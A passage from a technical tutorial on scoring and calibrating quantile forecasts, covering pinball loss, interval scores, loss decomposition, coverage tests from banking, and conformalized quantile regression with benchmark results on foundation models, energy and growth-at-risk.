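| Forecast | Average absolute error | Average pinball loss at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (true median) | 16.0 | 7.98 |
| 112.8 (the narrow forecaster's 0.9 quantile) | 19.1 | 4.44 |
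| 125.6 (true 0.9 quantile) | 27.5 | 3.51 |

The two measures rank the forecasts in opposite orders. A developer who compared two models' 0.9 quantiles by absolute error would choose the model whose quantile is too low.

Other error measures can favour different forecasts. Ziegel (2025), in *Point predictions and elicitability*, returns to Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset, in which a pessimist narrowly beat the true mean on absolute error. An optimist who forecasts 5 every day, about five times the asset's average value, does far worse than the true mean on both squared and absolute error. But if each error is divided by the forecast, the optimist scores better than the true mean, at 0.86 against 0.97.

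### Pinball loss at different levels

Switching to the pinball loss gives each quantile the measure that suits it, but the losses at different levels are still not comparable with each other. Suppose the outcome is normal with standard deviation σ, and the forecast lies $z$ standard deviations above the mean. The expected pinball loss at level τ is then

$$L = \sigma\,\big[\varphi(z) + z\,(\Phi(z) - \tau)\big],$$

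where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$ and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability below it. If the forecast is the true quantile, $\Phi(z)$ equals τ and the second term vanishes. A perfect forecast therefore has an expected loss of $\sigma\varphi(z)$, which shrinks towards the tails along with the height of the curve. In the demand example it is 7.98 at the median, 3.51 at the 0.9 quantile and 0.53 at the 0.99 quantile.

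The loss at 0.99 is small because of the weights. The 0.99 quantile is 146.5 units. It exceeds demand on 99% of days, by an average of about 47 units, but each of those units adds only 0.01 to the loss. Each unit of demand above the quantile adds 0.99, but this happens on only 1% of days, and usually by only a few units.

A smaller loss in the tail therefore doesn't mean that the forecast is more accurate there. It is usually less accurate, because few past days fall in the tail. The next table shows the loss at each quantile level when the forecast is 10 units too low.

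| Level | Loss of the true quantile | Loss when 10 units too low | Observed coverage when 10 units too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 8.96 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 3.51 | 4.05 | 78% |
| 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 97% |

The same error adds 0.98 to the loss at the median and only 0.10 at the 0.99 quantile. Yet a shop that stocks up to the faulty 0.99 quantile will run out on 3.4% of days instead of 1%. If a developer averages the loss over many levels, a change of 0.10 at one of them is easy to miss. In percentage terms, the error raises the loss more at the 0.99 quantile (19%) than at the median (12%). In their growth forecasts, Amburgey and McCracken avoided the problem with averaging by reporting a percentage change for each quantile separately.

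### Ranking forecasters by an average over levels

Most rankings of quantile forecasts nevertheless use an average over quantile levels, and a forecaster with badly wrong percentages can rank above one with accurate percentages. For example, suppose the centre of the demand distribution changes each day with the temperature. The daily centres follow a bell curve around 100 with a standard deviation of 11.4 units, and demand varies around each day's centre with a standard deviation of 20, as before.

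An ideal forecaster knows the temperature and gives the true quantiles. The narrow forecaster also knows the temperature, and so gets every median right, but gives intervals half as wide as they should be. A less informed forecaster ignores the temperature. Without it, demand has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20^2 + 11.4^2} = 23$, so this forecaster gives calibrated quantiles of 70.5, 100 and 129.5 every day.

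The formula above gives all their losses. The ideal forecaster's loss is $20\varphi(z)$ and the less informed forecaster's is $23\varphi(z)$. The narrow forecaster's 0.9 quantile is only 0.64 standard deviations above the day's centre. At that point $\varphi$ is 0.325 and $\Phi$ is 0.739, so the loss at the 0.9 quantile is $20 \times [0.325 + 0.64 \times (0.739 - 0.9)] = 4.44$. By symmetry, the losses at 0.1 and 0.9 are equal.

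| Forecaster | Coverage of 80% intervals | Loss at 0.5 | Loss at 0.1 and at 0.9 | Average over the three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 80% | 7.98 | 3.51 | 5.00 |
| Narrow | 48% | 7.98 | 4.44 | 5.62 |
| Less informed | 80% | 9.18 | 4.04 | 5.75 |

The narrow forecaster beats the less informed one even though fewer than half of outcomes fall inside its 80% intervals. Knowing the temperature reduces its loss at the median by more than the narrow intervals add at the two outer quantiles. The result depends on how much information the other forecaster lacks, because a calibrated forecaster with a standard deviation below about 22.5 units would have beaten the narrow one.

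Median error alone is even less useful for judging the spread. The narrow and ideal forecasters have the same medians, so their median errors are the same, and would still be the same if the narrow forecaster's intervals were a tenth as wide.

Forecasters use several summary scores built from the pinball loss:

- **Weighted quantile loss** adds up twice the pinball loss over all levels and forecasts and divides by the total of the absolute outcomes. Many developers then divide by the number of levels, as the next table does. The division by the outcomes removes the units, so that sales and temperatures can appear in one table.
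- **The continuous ranked probability score**, familiar from the comparison of Hamill's forecaster with its rivals, covers every level between 0 and 1. It needs a full distribution, and weighted quantile loss approximates it with a few levels.
- **The interval score**, also called the Winkler score, applies to one interval and leaves out the median. For an interval from $\ell$ to $u$ with a stated coverage of $1-\alpha$, it is the width $u - \ell$ plus a penalty of $2/\alpha$ for each unit by which the outcome lies outside.

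Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, write the interval score as $2/\alpha$ times the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so the penalty is ten for each unit the outcome falls outside the interval, and the score is ten times the sum of the losses at 0.1 and 0.9. The next table applies all these measures to the three forecasters, and a lower score is better on every measure.

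| Measure | Ideal | Narrow | Less informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error of the median | 16.0 | 16.0 | 18.4 |
| Weighted quantile loss, nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 | 12.3% | 13.1% | 14.2% |
| Continuous ranked probability score | 11.3 | 12.2 | 13.0 |
| Interval score, 80% interval | 70.2 | 88.7 | 80.7 |

Only the interval score ranks the less informed forecaster above the narrow one. The narrow forecaster's interval is 25.6 units wide and has an average penalty of 63.1, while the less informed forecaster's is 59.0 units wide and has an average penalty of 21.8. Weighted quantile loss gives the narrow forecaster a bigger lead than the average over three levels did, because seven of its nine levels are from 0.2 to 0.8, where knowing the centre matters most. For someone who needs the 0.9 quantile, the relevant measure is therefore the loss at 0.9, where the less informed forecaster is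 better.

### Splitting the loss into three parts

A total loss rewards information and calibration together, and statisticians have worked out how to separate the two. The method compares the forecaster's average loss, $\bar S$, with the losses of two other sets of forecasts. One set is a corrected version, with loss $\bar S_{\text{rc}}$, in which each forecast gives way to the true quantile of the outcomes that followed forecasts of that value. The other is the best constant forecast, with loss $\bar S_{\text{mg}}$, which is the same quantile of all outcomes together. Then

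$$\bar S = \underbrace{(\bar S - \bar S_{\text{rc}})}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{(\bar S_{\text{mg}} - \bar S_{\text{rc}})}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar S_{\text{mg}}}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Miscalibration is the part of the loss that correcting the labels would remove. Discrimination is how much better the corrected forecasts are than a constant forecast, so it measures the information in the forecasts. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for every forecaster. The name is a little misleading, because better inputs can bring the total loss well below the uncertainty term.

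In the temperature example the less informed forecaster always gives the same numbers and so is the constant forecast. Correcting the narrow forecaster's numbers gives the ideal ones. Averaged over the three levels, the parts are:

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 0.75 | 5.75 | 5.00 |
| Narrow | 0.62 | 0.75 | 5.75 | 5.62 |
| Less informed | 0 | 0 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

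The narrow forecaster has as much information as the ideal one but loses most of the benefit. At the 0.9 quantile, its miscalibration (0.93) exceeds its discrimination (0.53), so it would do better there by forecasting the same number every day.

Bentzien and Friederichs (2014), in *The quantile score and its decomposition*, derived such a split for the pinball loss and tried it on rainfall forecasts from the German weather service. Gneiting and Resin extended it to a wide class of forecasts and further divided miscalibration into a part that can be removed by adding the same amount to every forecast and a part that remains. Adding 12.8 units every day would remove all of the narrow forecaster's miscalibration at 0.9. The timid forecaster from the calm and stormy days, who widened the intervals too little for storms, has a miscalibration of 0.19 at 0.9, and adding a constant to every forecast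 cannot reduce it.

The constant forecaster from the same example has no miscalibration by this definition. Its failure on stormy days counts as a lack of discrimination.

With real data nobody knows the corrected forecasts, so Gneiting and Resin estimate them by isotonic regression, which assumes that the true quantile never falls as the forecast rises. Their algorithm sorts the cases by forecast and starts with each case in its own group. Whenever a group's outcomes have a lower quantile than the previous group's, the algorithm merges the two groups and recalculates the quantile. The estimates of miscalibration and discrimination are never negative, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually show a little miscalibration in a small sample.

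Allen and colleagues applied the split to the interval score. Ziegel's lecture slides report results for six models that forecast bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. All their intervals covered between 88% and 90% of outcomes, but their interval scores ranged from 3.30 for a ridge regression, a type of linear model, to 0.79 for a neural network. Two of the neural networks had the same coverage, 90%, and the same average width, 0.59, but one scored 0.93 and the other 0.79. The first must have missed by larger amounts, as happens when a model gives narrow intervals on days that are hard to predict.

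Of the six models tested on a smaller dataset of school achievement, the one with the best interval score (0.22) had the shortest intervals but also the lowest coverage (87%). Its score was only 0.01 better than those of the next models, on 433 test cases, so this is an illustration rather than a strong finding.

### Comparing with a baseline

Pinball losses are comparable when they come from the same quantile level and the same outcomes. A perfect forecast of the 0.9 quantile has a loss of 3.51 for the product in the demand example and 0.88 for a product with a standard deviation of 5 units. The second loss is lower only because that product is easier to forecast. Weighted quantile loss divides by average sales, which removes the units but not this difference in difficulty.

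Comparing each loss with that of a simple baseline on the same outcomes removes much of it. Gneiting and Resin describe the usual measure, the skill score:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\bar S}{\bar S_{\text{mg}}} = \frac{\text{discrimination} - \text{miscalibration}}{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The score is positive when the forecast beats the best constant and negative when it does worse. In the temperature example, the ideal forecaster has a skill of 13% at every level because each loss is 20/23 of the constant's. This could not be seen from its raw losses of 7.98, 3.51 and 0.53. The narrow forecaster's fault in the tail is now obvious, because its skill falls from 13% at the median to −10% at the 0.9 quantile and −135% at the 0.99 quantile.

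Gneiting and Resin applied the score to the Bank of England's quarterly inflation forecasts, which the Bank has published as full distributions since 2004. For the 0.75 quantile, miscalibration generally grew and discrimination shrank at longer horizons. Skill was negative at horizons of four quarters or more, so the forecasts were informative for at most three quarters ahead. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the Bank because the constant was calculated from the outcomes being forecast, so nobody could have known it in advance.

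A forecaster can choose a tougher or more realistic baseline, such as last year's value for the same week. The baseline matters when comparing skill scores from two reports, since a 20% improvement over a naive method may be less impressive than a 5% improvement over a good one.

Even in a fair comparison, one forecaster can score better than another by chance. Ziegel recommends a Diebold–Mariano test, which computes the difference between the two forecasters' losses in each case and checks whether the average difference is too far from zero to be due to chance. For time series, the test must allow for dependence between neighbouring cases. The test matters most in the tails, where a few extreme outcomes can determine which forecaster ranks higher.

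### The argument against the pinball loss

The narrow forecaster's win illustrates a more general criticism of the pinball loss. Chung, Neiswanger and colleagues argued in *Beyond Pinball Loss* (2021) that it strikes an arbitrary balance between calibration and sharpness, and that flexible models such as neural networks can shift that balance heavily towards sharpness.

They proved that for any quantile model with perfect average calibration on a finite dataset, there is another model with lower pinball loss at every level and worse calibration. In an extreme case, a model that had memorised the dataset could forecast a value slightly above each outcome at every level. Its loss would be almost zero, but all the outcomes would lie below the supposed 0.1 quantile.

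Such a model was trained on the outcomes it predicts, so the proof alone is weak evidence about forecasts of new data. Chung and colleagues' simulated example is more worrying for users. They trained a neural network on the pinball loss and evaluated it on separate test data throughout training. The test loss kept falling until the stopping point they chose using validation data, after 350 passes through the training data. Over the same period, calibration on the test data got worse, and the forecast spread ended up smaller than the true noise. They report that regularisation, the usual remedy for overfitting, didn't solve the problem.

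The timid forecaster's intervals are a counterexample, at least for average coverage, to their conclusion that a forecast sharper than the true noise can never be calibrated. But their experiment shows that someone who watches only the loss can miss a decline in calibration.

The defence of the pinball loss is that it is a proper score, as Chung and colleagues themselves say, meaning that no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true quantile. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) describes the purpose of proper scores as assessing calibration and sharpness together. A score must reward information as well as calibration to rank the climatological forecaster below one who knows tomorrow's temperature.

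At a single quantile level, the balance is less arbitrary than it looks, because the loss can represent the cost of having too much or too little stock. Averaging the loss over levels that the user doesn't care about makes the balance arbitrary.

Both sides can be right. The true quantiles have the lowest expected loss, but when two forecasts are imperfect, the one with the lower loss is not necessarily better calibrated. Chung and colleagues proposed training objectives that let the developer set the balance between calibration and sharpness. For evaluation, it is simpler to report both the loss and the coverage.

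### Weighted quantile loss and calibration in foundation models

Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, did this for time series foundation models. Earlier studies had used weighted quantile loss and similar scores as evidence that these models are well calibrated. Adler and colleagues measured calibration directly, for five foundation models and two baselines. The baselines were ARIMA, a classical method that forecasts a series from its own recent values and errors, and N-BEATS, a neural network that they trained separately on each dataset.

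The six datasets were hourly counts of online reviews, daily Walmart sales, blood glucose every five minutes, heart rate every second, daily crime reports in New York and monthly US patent filings. Each forecast covered 64 steps. The calibration error was the pooled error from the previous section, at the same nine levels. The error at the median was the mean absolute scaled error, which divides the absolute error by the average size of the change from one step to the next.

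On the glucose data, weighted quantile loss gave a misleading picture of calibration:

| Model | Weighted quantile loss | Scaled error of the median | Calibration error (points) | Relative interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 56.3 | 5.96 | 14.1 | 1.97 |
| TiRex | 56.6 | 5.84 | 3.1 | 0.91 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 57.9 | 5.99 | 3.3 | 0.97 |
| TimesFM | 58.2 | 6.05 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| YingLong | 58.4 | 6.04 | 4.2 | 0.76 |
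| Chronos-Bolt | 61.2 | 6.36 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| N-BEATS | 64.9 | 7.33 | 9.2 | 1.73 |

The ranking by weighted quantile loss is the same as the ranking by median error, apart from two swaps between neighbours. ARIMA comes first on weighted quantile loss but last on calibration. Its lead over TiRex in weighted quantile loss is only about half a percent, on data from 16 people, so the two are practically tied on that measure. ARIMA's calibration error, however, is more than four times as large as TiRex's.

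Adler and colleagues, following Chung and colleagues, attribute such results to a bias towards sharpness. That explanation doesn't fit ARIMA, whose intervals were too wide. On average they contained 28 percentage points more outcomes than they should have, and they were more than twice as wide as TiRex's. A forecast can therefore have a low weighted quantile loss even if its intervals are too narrow or too wide.

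On the crime data, N-BEATS had the lowest weighted quantile loss but a calibration error of 10.3 points, compared with 1.4 to 3.5 for the foundation models. It ranked only sixth of the seven models on median error, so weighted quantile loss doesn't always track median error either. On the review, heart rate and patent data, the model with the lowest loss had the lowest calibration error or was within half a point of it. The loss is often a fair guide to calibration, but users can't identify the exceptions from the loss alone.

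The foundation models were well calibrated on most datasets, with calibration errors near or below five points, and their forecasts showed no general tendency to be too narrow or too wide. On patents, however, all seven models had errors between 15 and 26 points. These errors are pooled across steps, so errors at individual steps may be larger.

The baselines did worse nearly everywhere, but ARIMA's result needs some caution. On artificial data made of independent normal noise, which ARIMA can in principle model perfectly, it had the smallest median error of all seven models but a calibration error of 12 points. Its intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been. Correctly calculated intervals should be close to the right width on such data, so part of ARIMA's calibration error may come from how the researchers turned its output into quantiles.

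Within a dataset, forecasts with larger median errors were no more likely to be poorly calibrated. Across datasets, however, the foundation models' median and calibration errors rose together, with a correlation of 0.90, mostly because both were high on patents. On glucose, their calibration errors were five percentage points or less, even though their median errors were about six times the average change between steps. That ratio is high partly because the forecasts extend up to 64 steps ahead, while the average change is measured over one step.

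Adler and colleagues also tested how the form of a model's output affects calibration. They replaced the final stage of each foundation model, which turns its internal summary into a forecast, with newly trained versions. Versions that produced quantiles, a heavy-tailed Student's *t* distribution or a mixture of distributions were about equally well calibrated. Those that produced a single normal distribution gave intervals that were too wide and had larger calibration errors.

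The other test used 256-step forecasts. Many models can only make these in blocks, feeding their own forecasts back in as if they were data. Intervals made this way were consistently too narrow, especially with short blocks. With blocks of 16 or 32 steps, one common procedure often left coverage more than 15 percentage points below the stated level. Feeding in random draws from the forecast distribution, many times over, worked better. TiRex and YingLong, which don't need to feed forecasts back in, tended to be even better calibrated.

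### Accuracy and uncertainty rankings in forecasting competitions

Large competitions offer another check on whether the best medians come with the best quantiles. The M4 competition, held in 2018, asked for forecasts of 100,000 series from business, economics and other fields. According to the organisers' page, MOFC's *M4 competition*, they ranked point forecasts by a combination of two scaled absolute errors and 95% prediction intervals by a scaled interval score. They reported the gap between observed and stated coverage separately.

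Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), who also took part, note in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* that the distance by which an outcome fell outside the interval was multiplied by 40. This is the interval score's usual penalty of $2/\alpha$, with $\alpha = 0.05$.

The University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions* credits the same method with both the most accurate forecasts and the most precise intervals. The method, by Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined a statistical model with machine learning. Its point forecasts were close to 10% more accurate than the benchmark, a combination of simple methods.

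We should expect some agreement, because a badly placed centre also worsens the interval score. In the demand example, the correct 95% interval has an expected interval score of 94. Moving it up by 20 units without changing its width raises the score to 151. There was similar agreement in a DrivenData contest to forecast water supply, where the two strongest winners beat the other winners on both medians and uncertainty bounds.

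We can infer little about the rest of a ranking from which method came first, and rankings are also unstable. Castle and colleagues found that the order of simple methods on the M4 data could change with the test period. So if a method places differently in two rankings, the difference may be partly due to chance.

The next competition, M5, had separate tracks for point forecasts and uncertainty, both on Walmart sales. *The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021) describes a task with 42,840 series and nine quantile levels, from 0.005 to 0.995. According to an attendee's notes, *M5 Competition Virtual Awards Ceremony* (2020), the improvements were largest in the middle of the distribution and marginal or negative in the tails. The notes are a weak source, and the 28-day test period is short for judging a 0.995 quantile.

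Nevertheless, we would expect this pattern from the way the loss is calculated. For a perfect forecast of a normally distributed outcome, the four outermost of the nine M5 levels contribute only 9% of the total pinball loss. A team that wants to lower the unweighted average loss over the nine levels therefore has much more to gain near the median, even if the user cares most about the days when the shelves are empty.

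## Testing and correcting stated coverage

A low average loss does not show that one outcome in ten lies above the 0.9 quantile, so coverage needs a separate check. This check requires only past forecasts and the outcomes that followed, provided the model was not trained on those outcomes.

### Counting below each quantile

The share of outcomes inside an interval can be right even when both ends are wrong. Suppose a forecaster in the demand example gives 79.3 and 132.9 as the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, but they are really the 0.15 and 0.95 quantiles. Demand still falls between them on 80% of days, but it falls below the interval on 15% of days and above it on only 5%. A shop that stocks 132.9 units because it accepts running out one day in ten will run out one day in twenty, and will pay for more stock than its target requires.

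Checking each quantile separately exposes both errors. Plotting the share of outcomes at or below each quantile against its stated level gives a calibration curve, which follows the diagonal if the levels are right on average. For the narrow forecaster, who gave 87.2 and 112.8 for the same two quantiles, 26% of outcomes are at or below the first and 74% are at or below the second. The curve is above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, which is typical of intervals that are too narrow.

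### The quantile reliability diagram

A calibration curve still pools all the forecasts at each level. Gneiting and Resin's quantile reliability diagram shows one level, such as 0.9, and separates the cases by forecast value. The horizontal axis gives the forecast, and the vertical axis gives the 0.9 quantile of the outcomes that followed forecasts of about that value. Gneiting and Resin estimate the vertical values with isotonic regression, the same grouping method they use to split the pinball loss. If the 0.9 quantile of demand is 130 whenever the forecast is 130, and likewise for other values, the line follows the diagonal.

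The timid forecaster, who adjusts too little for storms, gives a 0.9 quantile of 117.3 on calm days and 130 on stormy ones. The true quantiles are 112.8 and 138.4. The diagram therefore has a point below the diagonal for calm days and a point above it for stormy days, although the calibration curve shows no error at this level. By contrast, when the narrow forecaster's medians follow the temperature, the line is parallel to the diagonal and 12.8 units above it.

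The forecaster who ignores the weather and forecasts 125.8 every day produces a single point on the diagonal, so the fault shows up only in a separate diagram for stormy days.

In a small sample the line strays from the diagonal even if the forecasts are perfect. Gneiting and Resin add a consistency band, the range in which a calibrated forecast's line would usually lie. They estimate it for a quantile by resampling the forecast errors, adding them to the forecasts, and redrawing the line many times. They call this "crude yet viable" because it assumes that the errors are independent of the forecasts. That assumption fails in the weather example, where higher forecasts occur on stormy days and have larger errors.

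### What a sample can establish

With 100 independent forecasts and a true coverage of 90%, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and will usually be between 84% and 96%. A sample this small therefore can't prove that a forecast with 86% observed coverage is overconfident, or that one with 90% is right. The next table gives the usual range for larger samples and the probability of falling below it if true coverage is only 85%.

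| Independent forecasts | Usual range if true coverage is 90% | Probability of a result below the range if it is 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% to 96% | 33% |
| 400 | 87% to 93% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | over 99% |

With 100 forecasts, a user would miss this fault two times out of three.

Testing extreme quantiles takes much more data. Suppose outcomes exceed a forecast 0.99 quantile 3% of the time instead of 1%. In 100 forecasts, there is a 5% chance of no exceedances and a 15% chance of exactly one, so about one time in five the record will look as good as a correct forecast's record usually does. Even in 250 forecasts, there is a 13% chance of four or fewer exceedances, a result that a correct 0.99 quantile would produce 89% of the time.

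These figures assume that the forecasts are independent. Forecasts made every day for a week ahead are not, because they overlap. An unforeseen heatwave affects every forecast already issued for that week, so one surprise produces several misses. Even a perfect forecaster's misses cluster this way. Forecasts for many shops on the same day also share that day's weather, so 1,000 shops observed for ten days do not provide 10,000 independent tests.

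The loss of information can be large. If the correlation between hits on neighbouring days is $r$, and shrinks by the same factor with each further day, then $n$ forecasts are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 forecasts are worth 33, and the usual range for a true 90% widens to between 80% and 100%. One remedy is to test only forecasts that do not overlap, such as every seventh forecast for a week ahead. Another is to bootstrap the record in blocks of neighbouring days, as for confidence intervals.

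### Two tests from banking

Value at risk is a high quantile of a portfolio's daily loss, often the 0.99 quantile, which the loss should exceed on only 1% of days. Regulators tie the capital a bank must hold to its value at risk. A bank can therefore lower its capital requirement by understating the quantile, so supervisors need a way to test it.

Kupiec's *Techniques for Verifying the Accuracy of Risk Measurement Models* (1995) tests whether the number of exceedances fits the stated probability. If losses exceed the limit on $x$ of $n$ days, the observed rate is $\hat p = x/n$. The test compares how likely the record is under this rate and under the stated rate $p$:

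$$LR = 2\left[x \ln\frac{\hat p}{p} + (n-x)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-p}\right].$$

The statistic is zero when the two rates agree and grows as they move apart. The test rejects the limit at the 5% level when the statistic exceeds 3.84.

Losses should exceed a correct 1% limit an average of 2.5 times in 250 trading days, about a year. The test rejects a limit when the statistic is above 3.84, so a limit with six exceedances passes at 3.56 and one with seven fails at 5.50. A limit that losses actually exceed on 3% of days still has a 37% chance of passing. A limit with no exceedances in the year fails as too cautious, with a statistic of 5.03, although a correct limit has an 8% chance of producing such a year. The 3.84 threshold is also only approximate when so few exceedances are expected.

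Kupiec's test ignores the order of the misses, although a bank can survive ten bad days spread over a year more easily than ten in two weeks. Christoffersen's *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (1998) therefore adds a test of whether a miss is more likely on the day after another miss.

Take 100 daily forecasts of the 0.9 quantile with ten misses, four of which came directly after another miss. Kupiec's statistic is exactly zero, since ten misses are what the label promises. But a miss followed 4 of the 10 misses and only 6 of the 89 hits that had a next day on record. Let $a$ be the probability of a miss after a hit and $b$ the probability of a miss after a miss. The likelihood of the sequence is

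$$L(a,b) = (1-a)^{83}\,a^{6}\,(1-b)^{6}\,b^{4}.$$

The test statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihood at the observed rates, 6/89 and 4/10, and the log-likelihood at a common rate of 10/99. It equals 7.4, well above the threshold of 3.84, so the clustering is unlikely to be due to chance. The sum of the two statistics tests the number and the order together, with a threshold of 5.99.

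Christoffersen's test compares each day only with the day before. If misses came exactly every tenth day, anyone could predict the next one, yet the statistic would be 2.25 and the forecast would pass. The test also assumes that a correct forecast's misses are independent, so it suits one-step-ahead forecasts and would wrongly reject good forecasts for overlapping periods.

### Conformalized quantile regression

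If a test finds poor coverage, past errors can also supply the correction. The best-known method is conformalized quantile regression, which Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced in a 2019 paper of that name. It works with any model that outputs a lower and an upper quantile:

1. Split the past cases into two parts and fit the two quantiles, $\hat q_{\text{lo}}$ and $\hat q_{\text{hi}}$, on the first part only.
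2. Give each held-out case $i$ in the second part the score $E_i = \max\{\hat q_{\text{lo}}(x_i) - y_i,\; y_i - \hat q_{\text{hi}}(x_i)\}$.
3. Sort the $m$ held-out scores and take the one with rank $(1-\alpha)(m+1)$, rounded up, where $1-\alpha$ is the stated coverage. Call it $Q$.
4. For a new case, lower the bottom of the interval by $Q$ and raise the top by $Q$.

The score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, made negative if the outcome fell inside. For the narrow forecaster's interval from 87.2 to 112.8, a demand of 120 scores 7.2 and a demand of 110 scores −2.8.

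With 99 held-out days and a target of 80%, the rank is 0.8 × 100, so $Q$ is the 80th smallest score. In the demand example, $Q$ will be about 12.8, since demand falls within 12.8 units of the narrow interval on 80% of days. The correction doubles the interval's width from 25.6 to 51.3, which brings it close to the right interval, 74.4 to 125.6. If the original interval is too wide, $Q$ is negative and the correction shrinks it.

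The rank follows from the same argument as the shop's twelfth day of demand in an earlier example. A new day's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 old scores, so it has an 80% chance of being no larger than the 80th smallest old score. In general, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$, and if no two scores are equal it is at most $1-\alpha+1/(m+1)$. This guarantee holds however poor the quantile model is, although a poor model leads to wide intervals.

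The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases was equally likely. Demand that grows every year violates this condition, as does a river with wet and dry seasons. The guarantee also holds only on average, over both new cases and possible sets of held-out cases. If a particular set of 99 has unusually small scores, the true coverage of the corrected 80% interval stays below 80% until someone repeats the correction. True coverage will usually lie between about 72% and 87% with 99 held-out cases, and between about 77% and 82% with 999.

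High coverage levels again need more data. A 99% interval needs at least 99 held-out cases, and with exactly 99 the method uses the largest score. With fewer cases, only an infinitely wide interval has the coverage guarantee.

The basic method also does not fix the fault from the start of this section. The interval from 79.3 to 132.9 already holds 80% of outcomes, so $Q$ is about zero and both ends stay wrong. Romano and colleagues give a second version that corrects each end with its own scores. This controls the misses on each side separately but usually makes the interval wider. Both versions apply the same corrections to every case, so they have the same limits as relabelling when errors cancel between calm and stormy days.

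Holding out data also leaves less for training the model. If a linear model has ten training cases per input and the forecaster holds out half of them, coverage before the correction drops from about 72% to 64%, by the formula of Bai and colleagues. The correction restores average coverage, but the intervals tend to be wider because the model is worse.

### The correction on energy data

*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) tested the correction on 54 energy datasets, from national electricity demand to heat pumps, car charging and market prices. It compared pretrained foundation models with two kinds of tree model trained on each dataset, XGBoost and random forests, and forecast most series one to three days ahead. The table gives the median coverage of the 80% intervals and the median scaled continuous ranked probability score (lower is better).

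| Model | Coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 31% | 0.67 |
| XGBoost, corrected | 78% | 0.57 |
| Random forest | 1% | 0.95 |
| Random forest, corrected | 79% | 0.65 |
| Chronos-2 with weather and calendar inputs, uncorrected | 83% | 0.45 |

The random forest's 1% coverage is not a fair result for quantile methods, because the forest that Obermeier and colleagues trained for each quantile level predicted the mean. The supposed quantiles differed only because the forests had different settings, so the intervals had almost no width. The correction in effect put a fixed margin around a single best guess. XGBoost's 31% is better evidence about quantile methods, though part of the shortfall probably arose because the model forecast one step at a time and fed its own forecasts back in. Adler and colleagues also found that this procedure made intervals too narrow.

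If the errors followed a bell curve centred on the forecast, raising coverage from 31% to 78% would require intervals about three times as wide. Even with the extra width, XGBoost's score improved by 16%. Chronos-2 without any correction still scored better than the corrected XGBoost, because adjusting an interval's ends adds no information about where the outcome will be.

Coverage in some tests was far below the median. For market prices, the corrected XGBoost intervals covered 27% of outcomes or less in a tenth of the tests. Each test spans a single window of a few days at most, so one price spike can make the intervals miss most of the outcomes in it, and coverage will vary somewhat between tests even for good intervals.

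The benchmark has 17,010 tests per model, but they are far from independent. They come from 54 series with 35 windows each, and the researchers forecast each window at three horizons and with three lengths of history. The windows start 132 steps apart, while two of the horizons are 192 and 288 steps, so consecutive forecasts at those two horizons overlap.

### A one-sided version for growth-at-risk

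A central bank that monitors growth-at-risk needs one low quantile rather than an interval. *Calibrated Quantile Prediction for Growth-at-Risk* (Bogani, Fontana and colleagues, 2024) adapts the correction to this case. The score of a held-out quarter is the forecast quantile minus actual growth, so it is positive when growth fell below the quantile. For the 0.05 quantile, the method subtracts the 95th percentile of these scores from new forecasts. If the quarters are exchangeable, growth then has at most a 5% probability of falling at or below the corrected value.

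Bogani and colleagues corrected the quantile so that the probability of an outcome below it is guaranteed to be at most the stated level, because policymakers want a ceiling on how often bad outcomes occur. When the original quantile is too high, this correction lowers it, which makes the forecast more pessimistic. Correcting the upper end of an interval would have guaranteed a probability of at least the stated level.

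The first test of the method used simulated series with heavy-tailed noise and one input for every 2.5 to 10 observations. For each of 20 quantile levels, the error was the gap between the stated level and the share of new outcomes below the forecast. Ordinary quantile regression was off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average, and more data at the same ratio of inputs to observations hardly helped. The corrected version was off by 1.2 points with 98 observations and by 0.4 points with 998, although it fitted the model on only half of them. In another simulation without extra inputs, quantile regression already did well, and the noise added by the correction raised the error from 1.1 to 1.5 points in the smallest samples.

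The test on real data used US growth from 1973 to 2016. The researchers refitted the models each quarter and forecast growth one quarter and one year ahead. As predictors, they used either the Chicago Fed's financial conditions index or a set of summary series built from its components. The errors below are again average gaps between stated and observed shares, in percentage points.

| Model and inputs | One quarter ahead: before, after | One year ahead: before, after |
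|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression, index | 12.5, 7.5 | 17.7, 11.5 |
| Quantile regression, components | 7.5, 2.8 | 7.9, 2.3 |
| Quantile random forest, index | 10.4, 1.7 | 19.2, 9.1 |
| Quantile random forest, components | 6.4, 5.1 | 9.4, 8.6 |

The correction reduced the error in all eight comparisons, by amounts ranging from slight to large. But Bogani and colleagues found no evidence that the guarantee held. In many cases, growth fell below the corrected quantiles more often than the stated level allowed, which the one-sided version should prevent. They attribute this to dependence between quarters, which violates exchangeability.

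The record is also short for the quantiles that matter most. Holding out half of 44 years of quarterly data gives 88 quarters, but a finite correction at the 0.01 level would need at least 99, even if the quarters were exchangeable. A bank can use the corrected figure as an improved estimate, but it should not treat 5% as a ceiling on the miss rate.

### Corrections for series that change

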